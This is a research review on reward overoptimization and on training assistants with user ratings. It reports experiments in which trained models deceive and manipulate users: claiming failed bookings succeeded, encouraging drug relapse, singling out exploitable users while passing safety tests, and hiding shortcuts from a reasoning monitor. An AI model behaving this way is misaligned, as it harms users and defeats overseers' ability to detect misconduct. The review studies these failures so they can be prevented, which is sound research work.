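*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train the assistant directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Removing the explicit proxy therefore doesn't prevent overoptimization. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent it either, and may have made it worse.

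In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked how much optimization a given amount of data can support. In their model, the achievable gain grows as the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Optimizing further than the data support risks overoptimization. They tested how the gain depends on the amount of data, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters, best-of-*n* with *n* up to 8,192, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score followed the predicted curve closely, even when random noise had flipped a third of the labels. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the square root of its logarithm by only about 40%.

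All three studies treat the gold standard as the truth, and they model or simulate judgments of single answers, which are closer to immediate approval than to reported endorsement. Training on an endorsement survey would involve two gaps, one between the reward model's prediction and what users say, and another between what users say and how much they benefited. The curves describe the first gap, which fresh data narrows. By the 2022 formula, splitting the same distance *d* into *k* rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, adds β*d* log *k* to the final gold score. Fresh answers don't narrow the second gap, because if the assistant has persuaded its users, a new survey just records the persuasion more accurately.

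Influence can also spread through training without earning any reward itself. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, borrow the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that can be read off a model's answers, it states that

change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, trait)

where ω is the factor by which an update multiplies an answer's probability. A trait becomes more common if it tends to appear in the answers that training reinforces, whether or not it helped to earn the reward.

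In one experiment, researchers trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded it only for correct answers. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and the share of suggestions that were right varied from 10% to 90% across training runs. Models trained on suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test, even though they had never been rewarded for agreeing. Similarly, if the assistants that help most also praise the user's decisions, training on endorsement could increase the praise even if the praise never changed a user's survey answer. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

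### Watching, gating and training

Choosing once among five versions is weak selection, at 0.81 nats. Repeated gates are another matter, because the influence in one winner carries over into the next round of candidates. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) treats successive versions of an agent as a lineage under selection, in which each version inherits its way of trading off two goals. The same idea works for release gates. Split *M* into influence and survey error, each with a variance of 0.5. Every month the company builds five candidates that vary around the last winner, surveys their users, and ships the best. After a year, the winning score is 15.2 higher than the first average. Benefit accounts for 9.9 of that, influence for 4.9, and survey error for only 0.4, because each new survey draws fresh error while influence stays in the product. Choosing once among all 60 candidates at the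 start would have raised the score by just 3.3. (The calculation assumes that every round offers as much variety as the first, so it probably overstates a real year.)

In the example, this kind of gate helped users a lot. But nobody can see how much of a gain in the score comes from benefit to users and how much from influence on them, and the benefit may stop growing first. If later candidates all help about equally but differ in how persuasive they are, nearly all further gains in the score will come from influence.

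Tying a monitored score to staff goals also turns it into a target. A product manager whose bonus depends on the April survey can change the assistant, but also the wording of the question, the day it goes out, and the users who receive it. People can work out what would raise the score, so their search may be more effective than trying the same number of options at random. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, describes a public example involving immediate approval on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between models' answers. For the launch of Llama 4 in April 2025, Meta entered a variant tuned for those voters, with long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji, and it ranked second. The model Meta released ranked far lower.

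Training usually goes furthest, because each update starts from the assistant that the previous one produced. In the 2022 experiments, reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model in KL divergence than best-of-*n* did for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. The rise in the optimized score is a better one, so a company that wants a single measure of optimization strength could track how much its survey score has risen since it began selecting on that score.

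| Use of the survey | Object of selection | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring metric | Nothing | None, if nobody acts on it |
| Monitoring metric tied to staff goals | Product changes, survey wording and timing | Depends on the ingenuity of the staff |
| One release gate, five versions | Whole versions | Weak |
| A release gate every month | A lineage of versions | Accumulates with each release |
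| Training reward | Individual replies, over many updates | Usually the strongest |

A developer can reduce a training reward's influence by mixing it with others, as Meta did when it tried three different weights on predicted user approval. But a flawed reward can do harm even if it never ranks a poor reply highest. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that training can stall near a poor reply if that reply scores above the assistant's current average but below the best available score.

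### Keeping a detector out of training

Suppose the company also builds a detector for influence, such as a classifier that flags replies telling users how well everything turned out. The company could subtract the detector's reading from the reward, or keep the detector out of training and only look at the results. The reason to keep it out is that training against a detector makes its readings less informative.

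A simple example shows why. Influence has a visible part *V*, which the detector catches, and a hidden part *H*, which it misses. Benefit has a variance of 1, and each part of influence has a variance of 0.5. All three are independent, and there is no survey error. The company picks the best of 16 versions.

| Selection rule | Benefit | Visible influence | Hidden influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest *E* | 1.25 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
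| Highest *E* − *V* | 1.44 | 0 | 0.72 |

The penalty raises benefit here and cuts total influence from 1.25 to 0.72. But it also increases hidden influence, and the detector now reads zero. Under the first rule, the company could have detected half the problem and looked for the rest.

This case also favors the penalty, because visible and hidden influence vary separately in it. If an assistant can reword the same trick until the classifier misses it, the penalty only turns visible influence into hidden influence. For this reason, Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that developers should train only on a model's output, never on the methods they use to catch it misbehaving.

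Google came across an example by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning, where the model had often disclosed them. According to figures from Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), wording related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent over the run, while signs of them in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

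In a comparable run without the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them, but not that it caused the extra shortcuts. This was also a single small run, separate from any production model, and the shortcuts gamed a task's grading and didn't involve a user's judgment, either immediate or later.

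In an older experiment described in Lambert's *Over Optimization*, researchers split a set of human preference data in half, trained one reward model on each half, and optimized an assistant against only the first model. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second. The second model thus exposed errors specific to the first, but it could not have exposed errors common to both halves of the data, such as a liking for flattery among the raters. A second endorsement survey sent to the same influenced users would have the same weakness.

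A company also can't keep a detector entirely free of optimization pressure, because a detector protects users only if its results can change decisions. If the company scraps a version because the classifier flagged it, it has selected once against the influence that the classifier can detect. If it rebuilds the assistant every night until a version passes, it is running best-of-*n* against its own detector. Using a flag to find and repair the cause, such as a survey question that rewards cheerful summaries, weakens the detector less than rewarding versions for passing. Even then, the company needs another measure, one it didn't use to choose the repair, to learn whether the repair worked.

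## Training experiments with simulated users and paid raters

Unlike a company reading its survey scores, experimenters can tell whether a higher score reflects real benefit, because they set the facts themselves. They know whether a booking went through or whether a television has the right screen, so they can check an assistant's claims while training it to earn high ratings. In most of these experiments, a second language model plays the user and rates the assistant's replies right away, so the reward is a form of immediate approval.

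### Four settings where honesty scores badly

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on ratings from simulated users in four settings. The table shows the average rating out of 10 for each setting, before and after training.

| Setting | The user's situation | What the assistant learned to do | Before | After |
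|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants support for a harmful habit | Encourage the habit | 4.30 | 8.61 |
| Booking | Wants a ticket or table, and can't see that the booking tool has failed | Claim success, or cast doubt on the plan | 2.91 | 8.28 |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to do something harmful | Leave out the risks | 8.35 | 9.50 |
| Politics | Asks a slanted question | Agree, however extreme the view | 6.76 | 9.62 |

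The model playing the user rated each reply from 1 to 10. Real products mostly collect thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback, but the simulated users gave it too often. The researchers therefore ranked whole conversations by average rating, treated the top sixteenth as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and discarded the rest. They then applied Kahneman–Tversky optimization, which makes approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely without needing two answers to the same request. They collected new conversations with the updated model and repeated the cycle until ratings leveled off.

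The model had already had safety training, and at first it almost always behaved well, except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. When a chef recovering from a heroin overdose said that a food critic was coming that night, the trained assistant encouraged him to use heroin again. It told a transplant patient that skipping a dose of anti-rejection medicine would hardly matter. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

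In the advice setting, simulated users who took the harmful action had a good experience and rated the next reply higher, so the assistant could raise its ratings by persuading them to take it. This comes closest to user tampering, though it took only two turns. Williams and colleagues call what they found "feedback gaming" and keep "tampering" for deeper, more lasting changes to a person. When they let models reason before replying, they saw some signs of strategic manipulation, but the models mostly used the reasoning to justify the harmful answer.

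As in the recommender simulations, the researchers built in the reward. They found that a simple training method finds it quickly, even when it has to overcome safety training.

### When only 2% of users are exploitable

Many people in real therapy conversations would give low ratings to an assistant that praised their drug use. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed exploitable users with users who preferred sound advice. Each conversation began with notes about the user, like those an assistant's memory feature might keep. The notes described exploitable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users and to behave properly with everyone else.

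In one comparison, a restaurant owner named Mateo admitted shouting at his staff and his wife. When the notes about him described him as willing to examine his anger, the assistant offered to help him find its causes. It told him to yell more often when the notes instead described him as never doubting the assistant.

The ratings show why the notes mattered so much. Compared with the original model, an assistant trained only on exploitable users scored 4.3 points higher with such users and 5.4 points lower with the others, so encouraging a harmful habit raises the expected rating only if the assistant is at least 55% sure that the user is exploitable. If it couldn't tell users apart, low ratings from the 98% who disliked such replies would protect the 2% who rewarded them, but a memory feature can remove that protection by helping the assistant identify exploitable users.

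The assistant can also learn to tell exploitable users from others by cues unrelated to gullibility. In follow-up runs where half the users were exploitable, the notes differed only in whether the user liked red or blue, and the assistant learned the pattern faster than it had with gullibility. When there were no notes and the opening messages were identical or nearly so, it could still tell users apart by their next message, but it made more mistakes. In these runs, it behaved harmfully in about 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with others.

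Average ratings would give a company little warning that the assistant was mistreating some users. If 2% of its users were exploitable, replacing the original model with the one trained on that mixture would raise the average therapy rating from 6.74 to 7.13. Nearly nine-tenths of the increase would come from the users the assistant treated well.

### Safety tests and filters

Standard tests also largely failed to detect the harmful behavior. Williams and colleagues ran two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. The assistant that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the original model on all three, probably because the test questions contained none of the cues that triggered the behavior.

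The researchers also mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, they barely reduced the harm in therapy conversations, but they did improve the test scores. The toxicity score, for instance, fell from 0.12 for the original model to 0.04, so a company relying on that test would have judged a harmful assistant safer than the original.

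Using a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training worked better, but not reliably. The researchers tried a general instruction, a set of written principles, a five-point harm scale, and using the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid, but no version was consistently best. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the openly harmful material, but the assistant could still learn harmful behavior from the borderline cases that passed.

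In the booking setting, the filter stopped the assistant from lying about reservations, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead. One user wanted a pass to a film festival but worried that the subtitles would be tiring. When the booking tool failed, the assistant didn't mention the error. It agreed that the subtitles might be tiring and suggested watching a shorter film or a trailer first. The filter had access to the failed tool call and was instructed that hiding errors was deceptive, but this made little difference.

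The change also makes the problem harder for the user to discover. She will find out about a false reservation when she arrives at the restaurant, but if she stays home from the festival, she may never learn that the assistant failed to get a ticket.

### Training against human judgment

Simulated users might be easier to fool than people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using paid raters and questions with known answers. The models either answered a question about a long passage and argued for their answer, or wrote a program. The researchers trained them against automatic stand-ins for human judgment, then had people evaluate the results. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

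| Task and training reward | Change in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgments of similar answers | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general chat preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. The trained reading models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programs became harder to read, and even incorrect ones could pass the few tests the students wrote.

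The study has a serious flaw, however. According to Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, the training code cut the reading passages so short that about 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not see the passage. Neither the reward model nor the model being trained with it was likely to learn which answers were true, but a persuasive argument could still earn reward. The code also truncated roughly a third of the programming prompts.

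Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model, restored the passages, and switched to a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. Restoring the passages explains only part of this reversal. When they cut the passages again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. They tested only one of the three setups and did not rerun the human study.

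So the study is weak evidence that ordinary training on paid raters' judgments teaches models to mislead people. (Carroll also co-led the work with simulated users, which cited the human results as support.) The study is still some evidence of what can happen when rewards can't be based on whether an answer is true, since real people accepted more wrong answers after training. Advice about someone's life is often closer to that case. The project manager's conversations in March don't show a reward model whether the new job suits her, although the April answers it is trained on may contain some information about that.

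Paid raters are also probably harder to exploit than users. As Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually knows nothing about the particular rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. An assistant with memory can also learn what works on each user.

### Training for an audience or a mood

The simulated therapy users were designed to reward harm. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) used a more neutral reward, the choices of a simulated audience. Two small language models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different backgrounds, who chose between pairs of messages. El and Zou then trained each model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the audience's reasons.

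Training made the messages somewhat more popular, with win rates of 50.1% to 57.5% against the original models. In 18 of 20 comparisons, it also increased the share of messages that another model flagged as deceptive, populist or otherwise harmful, even though the writers were instructed to stay truthful. Some of the largest percentage increases started from very low rates. The share of one model's social media posts flagged for disinformation rose by 188.6%, from 1.66% to 4.79%. For the other model, it fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

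Popularity didn't rise in proportion to deception, either. One model's pitches became 57% more likely to misrepresent the product, while its win rate rose by less than a tenth of a point. Because the gain was so small, the deception may have spread as a side effect, as Soubki and colleagues describe. El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions, and they preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases. This is good evidence that the appeal carried over to human readers, but none of them bought and used the products.

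Other training methods reward how the simulated user feels. In *RLVER* (2025), the simulated user has an emotion score between 0 and 100 that changes after each reply, and the score at the end of the conversation sets the final reward. The researchers chose this partly to avoid the reward hacking that affects learned reward models. The score removes the error in predicting a rating, but it doesn't distinguish between feeling better because the assistant helped and feeling better because it flattered. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a pipeline that grades an assistant's attempt from the user's reaction, giving 100 if the result seems exactly right, 0 if it seems wrong, and 80 or 20 in between. Both signals arrive during or just after the conversation.

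### Rating after seeing the outcome

Users can later discover that a reservation was false or a sales pitch was misleading. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore showed raters the outcome before asking for a rating.

Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways to value a conversation with an assistant:

- foresight value = the user's expected utility, given what she believes after the conversation
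- hindsight value = her expected utility, given a model of the world that has not seen the conversation

Immediate approval tends to follow foresight value, which an assistant can raise just by making the user too optimistic. *Hindsight feedback*, a rating given after the rater has seen a real or simulated outcome, is meant to follow hindsight value.

One set of experiments used chatbots that advised simulated customers on products, restaurants and online courses. The chatbot could see each option's features, but the customer couldn't. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and two sets have it, at $1,438 and $1,860. Buying the cheaper one gives her a utility of 1, and buying the more expensive one gives her 1,438/1,860, or 0.77. Buying nothing gives 0, and buying a set without 8K gives −1. In one such conversation, a chatbot trained on immediate feedback recommended a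 third set, at $1,010, and said it had 8K, although the product data listed no resolution.

As Llama-2-7B was trained with reinforcement learning on immediate feedback in the shopping task, satisfaction rose to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while average utility fell to −0.71. Customers would have had a utility of zero if they had bought nothing. When the simulated rater learned whether the purchase met the customer's requirement before rating, satisfaction ended at 0.41 and utility at 0.18. The restaurant and course tasks showed the same pattern.

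The researchers then had 200 people shop with one chatbot or the other. Participants rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, rated the service again, and chose whether to keep or return the item. The regret rate is the share of buyers who returned their item.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
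| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a company relying on them would have missed the difference. This is strong evidence that seeing the outcome can expose bad advice. But the purchases were hypothetical and the median session lasted about five minutes, so the second rating was very different from a survey sent weeks later.

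### Why the outcome must be independent of the assistant

The remedy depends on where the outcome comes from. In training, a language model simulated the outcome without seeing what the assistant had said, so the assistant couldn't improve its score by distorting the simulation. The simulation didn't have to be very accurate, because errors that don't depend on the assistant's words only add noise that the assistant can't exploit. Utility still reached 0.12 when the small assistant model itself simulated the outcomes.

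In the human study, the experimenters told buyers whether the item was suitable. The project manager has no such source in April, and she has kept talking to the assistant since she took the job. In the three-policy example, hindsight therefore removes the advantage of policy P, which overpromised, but not that of policy S, which kept reframing the experience.

Liang and colleagues also prove that hindsight feedback approaches an ideal judgment as the rater sees more of what follows. After *N* steps, the unseen future can change the comparison between two assistants by at most

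γ<sup>*N*+1</sup> × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the weight on each step relative to the one before. If a step is a week, γ is 0.9 and weekly rewards run from 0 to 1, the limit is 5.9 after four weeks and less than 0.04 after a year. (The whole future is worth at most 10.) This supports waiting, but the proof keeps the user's preferences fixed, which is the assumption that Carroll and colleagues drop in their work on changing reward functions.

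Even an independent outcome can fail to show how good an assistant's advice was. One customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one costing $770 and the other $950, but the chatbot trained on hindsight feedback mentioned only the $950 model. It met her requirement, so she had no reason to complain, but her utility was 0.81 when it could have been 1. In the human study, people who bought nothing learned nothing more about the products, so their feedback would not have corrected a chatbot that talked them out of a good purchase, much as with the assistant that discouraged a user from going to the film festival.

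### How far simulated users can stand in for real ones

Liang and colleagues checked their simulated shoppers against people in ten scenarios, with 30 participants in each. The model's preferred store matched the majority's every time, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. This is reassuring for shopping with a clear requirement, but it is much weaker evidence about a person deciding whether to move to another city, who may not know what she requires.

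Simulators that rate well may also imitate people poorly in other respects. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes models trained to produce a hidden reaction, such as a rating or a private thought, before writing the user's next message. Training with ratings alone gave the best feedback but the least realistic conversation. Adding thoughts and written feedback made the conversation more realistic but the feedback somewhat worse. An experiment on long-term influence would need both good feedback and realistic conversation, because the assistant has to affect the simulated user over many turns as it would affect a person.

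No experiment has yet shown whether training can teach an assistant to reshape a user's judgment over weeks. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten turns, but the process was unstable and produced no more harm than training over one or two. Their result supports the narrower claim that assistants can learn to exploit immediate approval.

The researchers chose the 2% figure, so it doesn't estimate how many real users are exploitable. They also made the booking tool fail every time and made harmful actions reliably pleasant. Real tools usually work, and many harmful choices feel bad immediately, so the same incentive could be much weaker in an ordinary product. It could also be stronger for an assistant that knows its users well. Measuring how often real people are exploited would require following them after they use an assistant, but live tests such as those on Meta AI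 have so far mainly tracked what users approve of.

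## Randomized studies of flattery, approval and outcomes

Several research groups have randomly assigned people to assistants that differ in how readily they agree or how warmly they talk. Random assignment matters because people who want agreement may seek out agreeable assistants, so comparing the customers of two products gives only weak evidence about whether an agreeable assistant is good for people. Participants gave their ratings right after a conversation or at intervals during a few weeks of use, so the ratings measure immediate approval or something close to it. None of the groups reports asking people, once the consequences had appeared, whether they were glad they had relied on the assistant.

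### The accuracy-approval gap

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four personas. They told the accuracy-first persona to judge claims on their merits and disagree politely where necessary, the mildly flattering persona to acknowledge the user's view before gently raising concerns, and the strongly flattering persona to put agreement ahead of the facts. The fourth was the unmodified model.

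The researchers first tested how well each persona stuck to correct answers when a user kept pushing for a wrong one. Then 200 people each talked with one persona about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day workweek should become standard. Another 198 people each wrote two emails and revised them after getting feedback from one persona. A separate language model graded the drafts without information about which persona had given the feedback.

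| Persona | Accuracy under pressure | Satisfaction relative to accuracy-first (5-point scale) | Gain in writing score (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 81.9% | – | 0.34 |
| Unmodified | 59.6% | +0.64 | 0.29 |
| Mildly flattering | 44.7% | +0.47 | 0.32 |
| Strongly flattering | 8.7% | +0.52 | 0.24 |

All four personas scored between 53% and 55% on ordinary knowledge questions without pressure from the user. Their baseline knowledge was therefore similar, but they differed in how easily they gave way to pressure.

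Average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 for the accuracy-first persona and 4.41 for the unmodified model. People also found the accuracy-first persona less respectful than the other three and trusted it less than the unmodified model. Naveed and Fain call this the *accuracy-approval gap*. The accuracy scores come from benchmark questions and the satisfaction ratings from debates with no agreed answer, so the gap doesn't mean that people knowingly prefer wrong answers. The instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as its willingness to agree, so people may have disliked the way it disagreed.

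But the flattering personas earned no more approval than the unmodified model. That model was already quite flattering. On prompts about personal and social situations, it validated the user in 78% of replies, compared with 50% for the accuracy-first persona and 94% for both flattering ones. Approval seems to rise with agreement up to about the level that ordinary assistants already show, and then level off. If so, a company that tests a more flattering version against its current one will see little gain in satisfaction, while a company that tests a blunter version will see a loss. Ratings would then do more to keep existing flattery in place than to increase it. (With about 50 people per persona, the study could have missed a small gain.)

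Users of the accuracy-first persona added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 9 for users of the unmodified model, but the choice of persona made no detectable difference to the quality of the final emails. Writing a complaint about the wrong headphones may be too easy a task to show how much honest criticism helps.

### Harder tasks and personal conflicts

Sycophancy did lead to worse outcomes on a harder task. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students to repair two faulty machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors. Every student used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a corrective one for the other. For both chatbots, a model that could see the solutions listed the student's misconceptions, which the corrective chatbot addressed and the sycophantic one endorsed.

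Students improved their programs by 49 points with the corrective chatbot and 5 points with the sycophantic one, on a scale where 0 is the faulty program's performance and 100 is the fully repaired program's. Their ratings of the two chatbots' helpfulness and reliability did not differ significantly. With only 24 students, this is weak evidence that the ratings were equal, but the large difference in performance had little visible effect on the ratings.

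The students did rate the corrective chatbot higher on some questions, including how much they thought they had improved. Asking about results thus revealed something that asking about the chatbot did not. But the students could see their program's scores as they worked, and the project manager has no comparable score for her move to another city.

Personal advice rarely has a right answer to check against. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with an AI that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. The endorsing version agreed with users about as often as leading commercial models do.

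In the live chat experiment, people who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who talked to the disapproving version, and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined themselves in a written scenario. In messages to the other person in the conflict, half of the participants in the sycophantic condition apologized or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters in the other condition. Even so, people rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality across the three experiments, and in the live chat they were 13% more inclined to come back.

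Nobody followed these conflicts to see whether an apology would have helped. The experiments also lacked a neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as mild support. Some of the difference may therefore come from disapproval making people more apologetic rather than flattery making them less so. A later experiment gives some reason to suspect this. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one among 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, the sycophantic group blamed the other person no more than the neutral group did and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. The two results can both be right, because blame isn't the same as willingness to apologize.

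*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people in which brief political conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain. Chatbots that challenged people had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbots and considered them unbiased, but considered the challenging ones highly biased.

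The third experiment separated the effects of information and validation. As Hedrih (2026) explains in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, some versions of the chatbot supplied facts about the topic, while others only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes, and validation accounted for most of the enjoyment. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports a compatible result. Biased information had a strong effect on attitudes toward ranked-choice voting, and a sycophantic tone had a smaller effect.

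Training on enjoyment would mainly encourage validation, while training on reported endorsement could also encourage a one-sided selection of facts, such as a digest of successes that contains no compliments. This is a conjecture from the political results, since none of these experiments used facts about a user's past use.

### Liking against wanting

Most of these effects were measured in a single session. The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues shows how approval can change with repeated use. They distinguish *liking*, the pleasure someone gets from an experience, from *wanting*, the drive to seek it out again. The two usually go together, but in some forms of dependence people want something more while enjoying it less.

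Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after each session how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. Their main measure of wanting was how sad people felt each week when the conversations ended. This sadness grew over the month, and it grew faster with the warm, friend-like chatbots, even though their lead in engagement was shrinking. People also felt less understood as the weeks passed. Warmth made the chatbots more appealing throughout, but people did not rate the warm ones as more helpful.

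Participants differed in ways the averages don't show. About 45% both liked and wanted their chatbot more over time. Another 23% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. They estimate that the warm versions produced one more such case for every 23 people than the cold versions did, and one for every 11 when warmth was combined with conversations about emotional and personal topics. Sadness at the end of a chat is only a rough proxy for dependence, and the researchers did not diagnose anyone.

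Both measures peaked at a moderate warmth setting and fell at the strongest one, which seems to have put people off. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was a little below the peak. The peak resembles the leveling-off in Naveed and Fain's results, although warmth and agreement are different traits. A company that kept increasing either trait would probably see its ratings stall before long, at a level that already has side effects.

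Ibrahim and colleagues varied how much an AI agreed with users and kept its instructions about tone the same. The 1,364 participants either held 12 conversations on personal topics over three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or were in a control group that used no AI. The topics involved questionable choices, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, where uncritical support could do harm.

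Throughout the three weeks, people found the sycophantic AI more helpful than the neutral one and said they were more likely to act on its advice. They also felt better understood by it, and this feeling grew over time. In Kirk and colleagues' study, by contrast, the appeal of a friendly manner faded within a month. This suggests that time may not correct the higher ratings people give to an AI that agrees with them, but the comparison is only tentative because the two studies used different models and recruited people in different countries.

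People with the sycophantic AI became slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, averaging 5.51 on a 7-point scale against 5.70 with the neutral AI, though they spent about as much time with other people. They were also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to friends and family. A statistical analysis linked the lower satisfaction to how close the AI came to making people feel as understood as the humans in their lives did. The satisfaction measure was exploratory, and the study found no difference in emotional well-being between the AI conditions.

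If the effect is real, an endorsement survey could easily miss it. Someone who finds her friends a little less satisfying has no obvious reason to connect this with an assistant she finds helpful, so she may sincerely report being glad she used it.

In a last experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles, unlabeled, for three turns each and then choose one to continue with. Most people (54.6%) chose the sycophantic AI. They tended to say that it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging AI more often said that its advice was the most objective. The groups were about equally likely to cite useful advice.

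### Users who notice flattery

In the study by Bo and colleagues, 7 of the 24 students described a difference between the chatbots related to agreement, such as one reinforcing their ideas. Another 5 noticed only things like formatting or depth of explanation, and 12 noticed no difference. Several students blamed themselves, including one who thought he had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because he had asked it uninformed questions. Cheng, Lee and colleagues likewise found that participants often called the sycophantic AI "objective" or "fair".

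People who have used AI assistants for longer may be better at spotting sycophancy. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied about 3,600 posts and 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, written in the second half of 2025. Some users compared ChatGPT's answers with those of other models, and others tested it by posing as a different person. One startup founder proposed deliberately bad business ideas and found ChatGPT supported those too. Users who caught it reversing its position to suit them described losing trust in it.

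The evidence that people also use an assistant less is weaker. Noshin and colleagues cite an earlier study in which some participants reported cutting back on AI, but their own data are forum posts, which don't measure how much anyone used it afterward. Forum users are also a self-selected group, and some wanted the affirmation, particularly people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation.

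If annoyed users stopped using an assistant, that would somewhat limit how far ratings could push it toward flattery. But the limit applies only to flattery that people recognize, such as opening every answer by calling the question beautiful. Training on users' complaints could remove the compliments and leave the assistant agreeing with users just as often.

### When the user asks about her own reliance

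Suppose the project manager asks the assistant in late March, "Do I rely on you too much?" The assistant's answer could affect her later survey answers more directly than anything it told her about the job. The answer could also be useful. People often know little about their own habits, as the chat-history study with 52 donors showed, and an assistant with access to those histories could point out what they had missed.

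None of the experiments above tested how assistants answer this question or respond when users express pride or regret about using them. The closest evidence is about other judgments, and it suggests that assistants can be sycophantic in two ways.

Naveed and Fain tested whether each persona echoed the user's opinion. They asked for feedback on poems, arguments and mathematical work, with and without a statement of that opinion. Excluding ties, the unmodified model's feedback became more positive in 94.7% of comparisons when the user said she really liked a piece, and in 2.2% when she said she really disliked it. The accuracy-first persona echoed her less, with rates of 65.2% and 7.1%. An assistant that treated a user's reliance the same way would praise her if she was proud of it and agree that it was a problem if she regretted it.

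The assistant could also flatter her by soothing her regret. In an example from Cheng, Lee and colleagues, a user says, "I think I did something wrong," and an AI replies, "You did what's right for you." The reply contradicts the user but still flatters her. An assistant rewarded for a favorable answer in April would have more reason to soothe regret than to echo it, because she might not give that answer if it agreed that she had relied on it too much.

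To tell these patterns apart, researchers could write chat histories that vary the user's record separately from what she says about it. The user would either meet the goals she set or neglect them as she uses the assistant more, and then express either pride or regret.

| How the assistant responds | Good record, user voices regret | Bad record, user voices pride | Bad record, user voices regret |
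|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the record | "Your use looks fine" | "You rely on me too much" | "You rely on me too much" |
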